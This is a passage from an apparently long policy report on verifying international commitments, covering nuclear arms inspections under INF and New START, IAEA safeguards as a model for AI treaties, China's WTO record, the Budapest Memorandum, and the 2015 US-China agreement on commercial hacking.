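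START I therefore provided for twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition. Inspectors could check the first declarations and later updates, and visit new, closed or suspect sites. They could also count the warheads on selected missiles and watch the other side convert or destroy weapons. At exhibitions, each side displayed its missiles and bombers so that the other could record their features and recognise them later. Monitoring at the Votkinsk gate continued until the treaty expired in 2009.

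New START, signed in 2010, had lower limits and a simpler system. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each country could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. Each could also make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites that held only non-deployed ones.

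Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier that was also listed in a shared database. The parties notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, and exchanged full data twice a year. An inspector at a base could compare the identifiers there with the database. A missile whose identifier was unlisted, or listed at another location, would have been evidence of a false declaration, so a visit to one base also tested the records for the whole force.

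Warheads were harder to check because their shape is secret. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose after placing covers over the objects inside. The inspectors could then count the objects without seeing their design. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the covers lowered the security cost of an inspection without making the count less reliable.

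### Whether detection saved the treaties

The INF Treaty ended over a missile that its inspectors never examined. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the right to inspect had expired in 2001. After that, each side could rely only on its own intelligence.

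The old inspections probably would not have settled the matter, because the dispute was about range, which inspectors could not establish by measuring a missile. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then at shorter range from a mobile launcher on land. Together, the tests suggested a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. When Russia displayed the 9M729's canister in January 2019 and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, American officials stayed away because they thought such a display would prove nothing.

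In December 2018, Washington gave Moscow 60 days to return to "full and verifiable compliance" with the INF Treaty. The Moscow Times (2018) reported Russia's reply that the missile was legal and that the United States was inventing a pretext to leave the treaty and build its own missiles. Russia also accused the United States of breaching the treaty, including with missile defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

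If the American account is correct, the United States detected the breach through unilateral verification, but the evidence did not lead Russia to change its behaviour or admit the breach. Washington's main available penalty was to leave the treaty, which also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. In the earlier calculation's terms, P was not far below T. Leaving also freed the United States to deploy such missiles, which it had its own reason to want because China had never been bound by the treaty.

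New START broke down differently. Both sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty for blocking inspections and refusing to meet to discuss them, not for deploying too many warheads. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), from the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, reports his explanation that the countries had signed earlier arms treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed.

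Inspection is meant to stand in for trust, but inspectors need visas, flights and escorts, which the inspected state (the Prover) can withdraw once it no longer values the agreement. Satellites keep working in a crisis, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated" and asked for a modernized one, in a post quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia's suspension had already made the treaty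 unworkable. RFE/RL reports that he also considered a treaty with Russia alone obsolete because China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads.

Inspection probably helped bring these treaties about, since neither government would have accepted such limits on the other's word. It also gave each government reliable numbers on the other's weapons for years, but it could not make either one want the limits once its interests had changed. New START would have expired in 2026 even with perfect compliance, because its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021.

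### After New START

No treaty has replaced New START. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said in February 2026 that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Neither side can inspect the other to check compliance. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on the treaty, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster if the United States began to expand its own deployed force. Some older arrangements survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that both countries still operate nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock and notify each other of certain missile launches.

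On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and issued a short "declaration toward peace". They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect negotiations in the near future.

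Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the declaration useful but woefully insufficient. In 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, used the same sentence about nuclear war and also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations is more hopeful. It proposes that the three agree to announce missile launches in advance, since China voluntarily notified the United States and others of tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious step would be to apply New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers to all three, which China could accept because it is unlikely to reach that number. The Council acknowledges that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification. China says that the United States and Russia must cut their much larger arsenals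 first.

### What made missiles countable

A long-range missile is large, expensive and slow to build. It comes from one of a few factories, needs special launchers and crews, and has almost no civilian use. It also remains one object, so a code on its side identifies the same missile from year to year. A government could reveal how many missiles it had, and even where most of them were, without revealing how to build or defeat one.

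A frontier model has few of these properties. Anyone who holds its weights can copy them in hours, and a code attached to one copy can't be used to identify the others. The chips that train and run models are physical objects made in a few factories, so proposals for AI treaties usually start by counting chips. But a chip count doesn't show what the chips are computing, just as a missile count couldn't settle the 9M729 dispute, which was about what a missile could do.

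### Borrowing from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a problem closer to that of verifying AI commitments, because it checks a technology with large civilian uses. It is also a third party, whereas American and Russian inspectors worked for the inspected country's rival. Its checks, called safeguards, are meant to ensure that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

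In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools separately and looks for an equivalent of each for model development and for compute, the chips and processing behind AI. She sorts the tools by whether their information comes from the state itself, the agency's own inspections and measurements, or other sources such as news reports. She considers how technically complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

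Of the three tools Krawec discusses at length, the IAEA's database of open sources transfers best to AI. Software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts then correct the results. A version for AI could follow model releases, patents and hardware shipments. She rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company.

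Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than they must, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrates. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests, and they could add incident reports or the results of attempts to make a model misbehave. Such reporting depends on the companies' willingness, though she thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them.

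The physical inventory listing gets a low rating. A nuclear facility must list all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The agency then checks whether the opening stock, plus arrivals and minus removals, matches the current stock. A data centre could likewise submit a confidential list of its chips, servers and networking equipment, but the system would work only if a central body had the power to demand such lists, and no such body exists.

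These ratings measure only how easily someone could introduce each tool, and the tools that are easier to introduce may be less likely to expose cheating. The database requires nobody's consent, but a developer can keep a training run out of the news. The inventory is the hardest to establish, but it most resembles the declarations that made INF and New START inspections possible. Inspections based on declarations can still miss cheating, as happened before 1991, when the IAEA concentrated on the material that states declared and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

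Krawec thinks the IAEA's system works because it compares separate sources, and she recommends the same for AI. A developer that left a data centre off its inventory would then also have to keep it out of shipping records, company announcements and its suppliers' reports.

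## China and Russia after the Cold War: the expectation of convergence

When the Cold War ended, many Western officials expected that relations with Moscow and Beijing would need less checking over time. Inspectors still counted missiles, but the agreements of the 1990s on borders, troops and trade depended more on the hope that Russia and China would come to accept Western ideas about law, markets and the use of force. In terms of the earlier calculation, Western governments expected n, the loss from breaking a rule one believes in, to rise.

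### The expectation and its mechanism

Francis Fukuyama, then deputy director of policy planning at the US State Department, gave the idea its best-known form in 1989. In his article *The End of History?* he wrote that the world might have reached "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He thought that no other system would still claim to be a higher form of society, though he did not expect every country to become a democracy soon. The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* defends him by arguing that no serious competitor has emerged since. Even if that is true, it doesn't help anyone judge whether the Chinese government will keep a particular promise.

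In a speech in March 2000, President Bill Clinton urged Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations, so that American companies would benefit when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* describes the speech as the clearest statement of the theory that economic integration would in time lead to political liberalization.

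Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, expected political change in China to begin with trade. China would cut tariffs on products from cars to farm goods by half or more within five years, and foreign competition would then shrink the state-owned firms, which had given workers their homes, schools and clinics as well as their wages. As people left these firms for private and foreign employers, the Communist Party would lose much of its hold over them. He expected a more prosperous and independent middle class to want political rights, because China was "agreeing to import one of democracy's most cherished values, economic freedom", and people who had it would "demand a greater say". Cheap phones and internet access would help them, and he compared Chinese efforts to police the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

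Legal reform would come partly from outside, since an international body with binding dispute settlement would review some of China's most important decisions for the first time. The last step would be shared norms. Zoellick (2005), in *Whither China*, a speech he gave as Deputy Secretary of State, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder", one that works to sustain the international system as well as belonging to it. He thought shared values made relationships last, and that those built only on coinciding interests had "shallow roots". He also said that "closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society".

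Clinton conceded that WTO membership would not guarantee that China followed global rules or chose political reform. A week earlier, he had admitted in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (Clinton, 2000) that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. Zoellick warned that other countries would hedge against China as long as they were unsure how it would use its power.

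They had reason to be careful, because the argument fails if any step fails. Hypothetically, if each of four steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching shared norms would be 41 per cent.

China's economy developed roughly as Clinton expected. Income per head rose from about $1,000 in 2001 to about $13,000 in 2024, and a large urban middle class appeared. But the political changes he expected did not follow. The government built an effective system of internet censorship, and in 2018 the national legislature removed the limit on presidential terms.

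Chinese leaders also knew what Western governments were hoping for. They had long warned against "peaceful evolution", their term for Western attempts to change China's political system without war. A 2013 party directive known as Document No. 9 listed constitutional democracy and "universal values" among the ideas that officials should resist. A government that is told an agreement will transform its political system has good reason to accept the trade and guard against the transformation.

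### China's record in the WTO

China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001. Outsiders could check some of its promises fairly easily, but other promises depended on what Chinese officials intended.

Tariffs were the easiest to check, because governments publish their rates and an exporter soon notices if a customs officer charges more. China's State Council said in a 2018 white paper that the country's average tariff had fallen from 15.3 per cent in 2001 to 9.8 per cent in 2010, and that by then China had made all the cuts it had promised. The main American complaints have been about other matters.

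These complaints appear in yearly reports to Congress by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). The early reports were fairly hopeful. The *2004 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* describes China's accession to the WTO as in many ways the culmination of two decades of economic reform. The *2011 Report To Congress On China's WTO Compliance* still describes progress on some issues, but it also lists weak protection of intellectual property, policies that favoured Chinese technology, and discrimination against foreign companies in many industries.

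China's record in formal disputes is better than the later American reports might suggest. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* counts 47 complaints against China, compared with 156 against the United States and 89 against the European Union, although those two had joined six years earlier. It also cites evidence that WTO members as a whole comply with most rulings. In *Paper Compliance* (2014), however, the legal scholar Timothy Webster found that China usually changed the rules it had lost on but did not always open the market in practice.

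Two cases show the difference between compliance that outsiders can easily see and compliance that depends on how regulators apply the rules. In 2014 China lost a dispute over its export limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. By May 2015 it had removed the quotas and duties, and any trader could see that they had gone. In 2012 it had lost a dispute over restrictions on foreign payment-card companies. It eventually published licensing rules, but American Express did not get a licence to process domestic payments until 2020. The regulators could formally comply with the ruling and still take years to decide an application.

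Obeying the rare earths ruling also did not mean that China had accepted the principle behind it. In 2025 China again restricted exports of several rare earths, this time by requiring licences, which it justified on national security grounds.

### Promises that depended on intent

USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) also distinguishes between rules and principles, assessing China's compliance with WTO rules separately from its adoption of market-oriented principles. In an earlier edition, which Mayer Brown (2023) summarizes, USTR called China's record poor on both and said that China had "agreed to embrace the WTO's open, market-oriented approach". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Predatory Chinese Trade Practices May Require Extra WTO Responses, USTR Says* reports USTR's view that China's state-led approach to the economy had grown stronger over the previous decade.

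China does not accept that it promised to give this approach up. In February 2024 its commerce ministry rejected an American report and accused Washington of distorting China's achievements in building a "socialist market economy", according to Prensa Latina's *China rejects US report and reiterates commitment to WTO* (2024). The two governments therefore disagree about what China promised as well as whether it kept the promise. In USTR (2025), Ambassador Katherine Tai complained that after 23 years of membership China's economic system still ran counter to the WTO's "norms and principles", a charge too broad for any inspector to settle.

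The rules on subsidies are more specific, and WTO members must report their subsidies to each other. China reported none from its provincial and local governments until 2016. Mayer Brown also quotes USTR's charge that Beijing hides large central subsidies in "government guidance funds", state-backed funds that invest in favoured industries. Even when outsiders can trace the money, they may not be able to prove that it is a subsidy. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that state ownership alone does not make a company a "public body" under the subsidy rules. A complainant must show that the company exercises government authority, and the Chinese state holds much of the evidence.

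Technology transfer is harder still to verify. Clinton had said that American companies would be able to sell in China without having to "transfer valuable technology". USTR concluded in 2018 that officials still pressed foreign companies to share technology with Chinese partners, often orally and in private, and that companies kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Written rules were easier to challenge, and the United States successfully challenged some of China's rules on technology licensing at the WTO, according to the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner. The United States also imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, and in the Phase One agreement of January 2020 China promised to stop forcing or pressuring companies to transfer technology. Five years later, USTR found that China had carried out some of its intellectual property commitments under that agreement only partly or not at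 all, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Trade Representative Releases 2025 Special 301 Report* (2025).

Some promises required China only to keep trying. For example, it promised to seek membership of the WTO's agreement on government procurement, which would open its public contracts to foreign bidders. Djaghe records that China applied in 2007 and made seven offers, but had not completed the negotiations by 2024. An outsider can't easily tell from the number of offers whether Beijing is bargaining hard or stalling.

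China does not always keep promises that others can check. Under Phase One it also promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Trade statistics made this easy to monitor, and the economist Chad Bown found that China bought none of the extra amount. The pandemic was part of the reason, though Bown thought the targets had been unrealistic from the start. The tariff cuts, by contrast, suited reformers in Beijing who wanted more competition. Downs and colleagues' warning about easy treaties applies to these cuts, since China might have made many of them anyway.

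### China's complaints about the United States

USTR is an interested party, and so is the Chinese commerce ministry (MOFCOM), which has published yearly reports on American compliance with WTO rules since 2023. Monicken (2024), in *China issues updated report criticizing U.S. compliance with WTO rules*, says Beijing borrowed the idea from Washington. In its 2025 report, MOFCOM accused the United States of trade bullying, double standards in industrial policy and disruption of global supply chains.

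China's case is strongest on the dispute system itself. Clinton's *Letter to Congress Advocating Granting China Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2000) called the accession deal "enforceable", and WTO judgments were supposed to bind both countries. But the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, partly because it objected to rulings like the one on state-owned companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements* explains that the body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a country that loses a case can now block enforcement by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. In September 2020 a WTO panel found that the American tariffs imposed over technology transfer broke WTO rules. The United States appealed the next month, and the ruling has had no effect.

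China also says that Western governments broke a term of its WTO accession agreement. The agreement let other members treat China as a non-market economy when they calculated anti-dumping duties, which usually made the duties higher. Part of this provision expired in December 2016. China argued that the practice had to stop, but the United States and the European Union disagreed. China brought a case against the EU and then let it lapse, so the WTO never issued a ruling.

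These complaints show that the expectation of convergence applied only to China, though they don't show that China kept its own promises. Clinton asked whether China would come to accept the WTO's judgments, but hardly anyone in 2000 asked whether the United States would continue to accept them.

### Russia's promises and NATO's

The Western agreements with Russia had even less enforcement. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the means to launch them. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. Ukraine gave up the weapons, sending the last warheads to Russia in 1996.

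The memorandum had no enforcement clause. Its signatories promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council only if it faced a nuclear attack or the threat of one. If a question arose about the other promises, they had to consult each other. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine with troops.

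In May 1997 NATO and Russia signed the Founding Act, declaring that they no longer considered each other adversaries. They set up a joint council and promised to respect the sovereignty of all states. NATO was about to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. It said it had no intention of placing nuclear weapons in new member countries and that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" it would not permanently station "substantial combat forces" there. The two sides never agreed on how many soldiers that meant. The Act was a political commitment and had no inspectors of its own, though a separate treaty limited conventional forces in Europe and provided for verification. In 1998 Russia also became a full member of the Group of Eight (G8), previously a group of seven large industrial democracies. Its economy was much smaller than theirs, but Western leaders hoped that membership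 would encourage reform.

For a time, Russia seemed to be converging. It held competitive elections, privatized much of its economy and joined the Council of Europe in 1996. Political freedom then shrank under Putin. The change fits García Iommi's argument that a state can abandon norms it once seemed to accept, although Russian leaders may never have accepted the norm of respecting Ukraine's borders.

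In February 2014, after protests drove Ukraine's president from office, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea, and Russia annexed it the next month. Other governments quickly recognised what had happened, and in April Putin acknowledged the soldiers' role. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum required, but Russia did not take part and vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. The other G8 members suspended Russia and Western governments imposed sanctions, but Russia kept Crimea and backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. In February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country, and it vetoed another resolution the next day. Better monitoring would hardly have helped, because Russia had found the penalties of 2014 bearable and may have expected the same again.

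Russian officials deny that they broke the memorandum. Putin argued in March 2014 that the revolution had created a new Ukrainian state with which Russia had signed no binding documents. In 2016 Foreign Minister Lavrov said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. This is wrong, because the memorandum's first commitment is to respect Ukraine's borders.

Russian complaints about Western conduct deserve more attention. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's authorization, less than two years after the NATO-Russia Founding Act had affirmed the Council's primary responsibility for peace. Russian leaders also say that Western officials promised in 1990 not to expand NATO eastward. US Secretary of State James Baker suggested this during talks on German reunification, but no treaty includes it. In 2016 NATO decided to send a battlegroup of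 about 1,000 soldiers to Poland and to each of the three Baltic states. Russia called this a breach of the Act. NATO replied that the units would rotate and were not substantial, and that Russia itself had changed the security environment. Two months before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia demanded that NATO pull its forces back to where they had been on 27 May 1997, the day the parties signed the Act.

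The United States also interpreted the Budapest Memorandum loosely at times. Belarus had received the same assurances as Ukraine, and when it objected to American sanctions as economic coercion, the US embassy in Minsk replied in 2013 that the document was not legally binding. Washington also said that the sanctions did not breach the memorandum because they were meant to protect human rights. This does not excuse Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory, which was a far more serious breach. But the memorandum's vague commitments let each government excuse its own conduct and accuse the other.

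### Did engagement fail?

In *The China Reckoning* (2018), Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy in the Obama administration, argue that American policy towards China rested on false hopes. Successive governments expected trade to open China's economy and then its politics, and expected membership of international institutions to make Beijing support the existing order. They also thought American military power would deter China from challenging the United States in Asia. Campbell and Ratner find that none of this happened. They want Washington to stop basing policy on the belief that it can change China, but do not recommend trying to isolate or weaken the country.

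The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston replied in *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019) that such critics overstate the goals of engagement. In his reading, officials mainly wanted China to take part in international institutions and follow their rules, and few expected it to become a liberal democracy. By this narrower standard, engagement achieved much. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and made active use of the WTO's dispute settlement system. Johnston also objects to treating the international order as a single liberal system that a country either supports or opposes. China may, for instance, support the rules on trade and reject those on human rights.

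The speeches partly support both sides. In *Assistant Secretary of State Roth May 9 Speech on China*, Roth (2000) gave the administration's objective as a "strong, stable, prosperous and open China", a goal well short of democracy. Clinton needed votes in Congress and had good reason to stress the most inspiring consequences of a trade deal. But Zoellick had no bill to pass in 2005, and he still called closed politics unsustainable and spoke of working for "the democratic China of tomorrow". Johnston is probably right that most officials would not have judged the policy from year to year by China's progress toward democracy. Campbell and Ratner are right that the expectation of political change mattered, because it helped answer people who asked why the United States should strengthen a possible rival.

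USTR came close to Campbell and Ratner's view in January 2018, when it told Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO on terms that failed to secure an open, market-oriented trade regime. Someone could accept this criticism of the terms and still think China should have joined.

### The missing comparison

No one can know what China would have done if the United States had tried to keep it out of the World Trade Organization. It might have grown more slowly and had less money for its armed forces, or it might have become more hostile and felt less need to follow anyone's rules. Clinton told Congress that its vote would decide only whether American companies shared the benefits of China's membership, not whether China joined, so a refusal might have reduced American trade without changing China much. Similarly, no one can say whether Russia would have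 attacked Ukraine sooner, or not at all, if NATO had stayed out of eastern Europe or had admitted Ukraine in the 1990s.

The more confrontational American policy since 2018 does not fill the gap, because it began after China had become rich and powerful. Its results are also disputed. In a speech published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Zoellick complained that "costs are mounting and real results are missing".

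The record therefore can't show that engagement was a mistake, but it counts against relying on convergence to make up for weak terms. More than twenty years of trade and rising incomes did not give China the norms that Clinton and Zoellick hoped for, and Russia moved away from norms it had seemed to adopt. A government may hope that a rival's values will change, but it should ask what will happen to the agreement if they don't. In Ukraine's case, the memorandum had no terms that could compensate for the loss of Russia's goodwill.

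The United States has since tried narrower agreements with China, beginning with a 2015 promise about commercial hacking. The trade deal that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025 lasts only a year, and *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* notes that the United States is monitoring whether China complies.

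## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington a narrow agreement about one kind of hacking. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property through computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015). The agreement did not depend on China coming to share Western values.

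The agreement left both governments free to spy on each other's armed forces, diplomats and weapons makers. It also did not cover hackers who acted without a government's direction or knowing help. As under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether an act was allowed depended on its purpose. Stealing an engine design would break the promise if the design went to a carmaker, but not if only the army used it.

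Rennack and Theohary, in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, list three further points: the governments would answer each other's requests for help against malicious hacking, promote norms for how states behave in cyberspace, and hold a regular high-level dialogue. Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* adds that the dialogue would meet twice a year and review "the timeliness and quality of responses". The duty to help was loose, since each side would cooperate in line with its own laws and report on its investigations "as appropriate", according to the White House text in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Neither side could inspect the other, and the agreement set no penalty for a breach. Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, report that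 Obama separately threatened sanctions against persistent Chinese hackers on the day he announced the deal.

### Different norms about spying

American officials thought that all states spy for their security, but that no state should steal trade secrets to give to its own companies. The threat analyst John Hultquist takes this view in an interview with The Cipher Brief, saying that China's willingness to target the private sector "flouts international norms". The distinction suited the United States because its companies had many trade secrets that could be stolen.

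The Chinese government had not accepted the distinction between commercial and security spying. Chinese officials denied hacking companies and said they opposed all hacking. They also pointed to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which indicated that American intelligence had spied on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. The US government replied that it did not pass what it learned to American firms. Many Chinese observers saw this distinction as convenient for the United States. In 2014 Xi also adopted a broad concept of national security that included the economy and technology, which made commercial and security spying harder to separate.

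China nevertheless signed the American wording, and within two months it had accepted similar language in an agreement with Britain and in a G20 statement. This is some evidence of an emerging norm. But China conceded little by making the promise, because it already denied doing any commercial hacking.

### The substitutes for inspection

The United States had to judge compliance from its own intelligence and the records of private security companies, which investigate break-ins for clients. Investigators compare an intruder's tools with those from earlier cases and examine the intruder's working hours, language settings and the servers involved. They use this evidence to infer who was responsible, which is called attribution.

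Such evidence had already changed American policy. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report that traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed him to freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks. By September, a few weeks before Xi's visit, newspapers were reporting that the administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

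### FireEye's study

The best public evidence of what followed is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye examined activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network), 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

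FireEye's monthly counts of active compromises fell steeply. China Digital Times (2016) quotes a Washington Post report of more than 60 in February 2013, and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Because the counts include every compromise active in a given month, an intruder who stayed in a network for a year could be counted twelve times. FCW also reports that FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013, but saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

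Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent in two years and reported that American security executives thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye itself concluded more cautiously that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped further shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

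FireEye could count only the intrusions it observed, and its customers were a large but not random sample. Weedon (2015), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gives the company 3,100 customers in 67 countries. FireEye acknowledged that its coverage varied by region but considered the overall picture reasonable. The counts for the last months are the least reliable, because Mandiant's figures for 2015 put the median time to discover an intruder at 146 days. A study published in June 2016 would therefore have missed many break-ins from that spring. This delay can't explain a decline that began two years earlier, but stealthier intrusions might explain part of it.

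The intrusions also continued. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor-related companies, although FireEye did not see them take data. Between August 2015 and March 2016, another group broke into an American technology company and began collecting files about navigation software.

### Evidence that the theft continued

In October 2015 the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into several American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. The American government took longer to accuse China publicly of a breach. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain their secrets, and that November it said the practice was continuing. USTR used these findings to justify tariffs,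 so it had an interest in the result.

In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking for a group called APT10, in association with a regional office of China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, the group had stolen data from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into managed service providers, firms that run computer systems for other businesses, to reach their clients. American officials said that this violated the 2015 promise, and Britain and other allies simultaneously made similar accusations. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts and denied that China had ever taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets.

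In July 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain, NATO and others jointly criticized Chinese hacking. The United States blamed hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security for a huge breach of Microsoft's Exchange email software, while the European Union said only that the attack had come from Chinese territory. China again rejected the charge and accused the United States of being the larger hacker. The Exchange case was weaker evidence of a broken promise than the APT10 one, because attackers who read thousands of organisations' email may be looking for political or military secrets as well as commercial ones. More recent cases are also weaker evidence. NSA (2026), a notice from the US National Security Agency, warns of a Chinese-linked group that targets military networks and critical infrastructure, which the 2015 agreement did not protect.

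### Explaining the fall and the return

Chinese hacking fell before September 2015, and APT10 seems never to have stopped. If the agreement had created a norm that Chinese officials accepted, hacking should have fallen after it was made and stayed low. The norm may still have influenced how China hacked. The New York Times, as quoted by China Digital Times, reported that American intelligence officials believed much of the work had moved from the PLA to the intelligence agencies, which could say they were after national security secrets. Choosing targets one can defend implies some regard for the rule, or at least for how others would respond to a breach.

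The timing fits American pressure better. FireEye's count was still above 70 in April 2014, the Justice Department charged the PLA officers in May, and the decline began around the middle of the year. The further drop before Xi's visit came as Washington was preparing sanctions. But the threat may have become less effective over time. The officers stayed in China and never stood trial, and Obama left office without imposing the sanctions. P in the earlier calculation rose again as Beijing learned that getting caught had few consequences. Once the trade war began in 2018, China also had less to gain from good behaviour, since it faced American tariffs anyway.

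The remaining explanation for the decline is that Xi was reorganising China's forces. Since 2012 he had been cracking down on officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which probably included hacking for private profit. In February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security. FCW quotes a FireEye manager who thought that consolidating the PLA's hacking units might have caused an "administrative lull in operations". The largest change, which put these units under a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline. It could have prolonged the decline, in which case hacking would have picked up as the new organisations settled in.

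Reorganisation also helps explain why the hacking became quieter. FireEye described the remaining threat as lower in volume but more focused. A count of break-ins can be misleading, because the number can fall while the amount of stolen information rises. APT10, for example, could gain access to dozens of companies by breaking into one service provider they all used.

The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom China Digital Times cites, attributed the fall mainly to Xi's campaign against corruption and his consolidation of hacking operations, and partly to American exposure of the hacking. That explanation seems the most plausible, though no one can say exactly how much each change contributed because they all came within two years.

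### Why attribution is weak verification

To show that China broke the 2015 promise, an accuser must establish that someone entered a network, that the intruder worked from China, that the government directed or knowingly supported the work, and that the aim was to help companies compete. Evidence from the victim's network is useful for establishing the entry and often the country, but much less useful for establishing the government's role or the aim. In the navigation software case, FireEye could see intruders gathering files but not who would use them. It noted that such technology could serve military, security or economic ends, and that outsiders could not classify the theft without knowing where the data went.

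State support is also hard to prove. FireEye described a mixture of government units, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals, and doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. Reuters (2016) nevertheless reports that FireEye and CrowdStrike were confident that the government or its contractors were carrying out the attacks.

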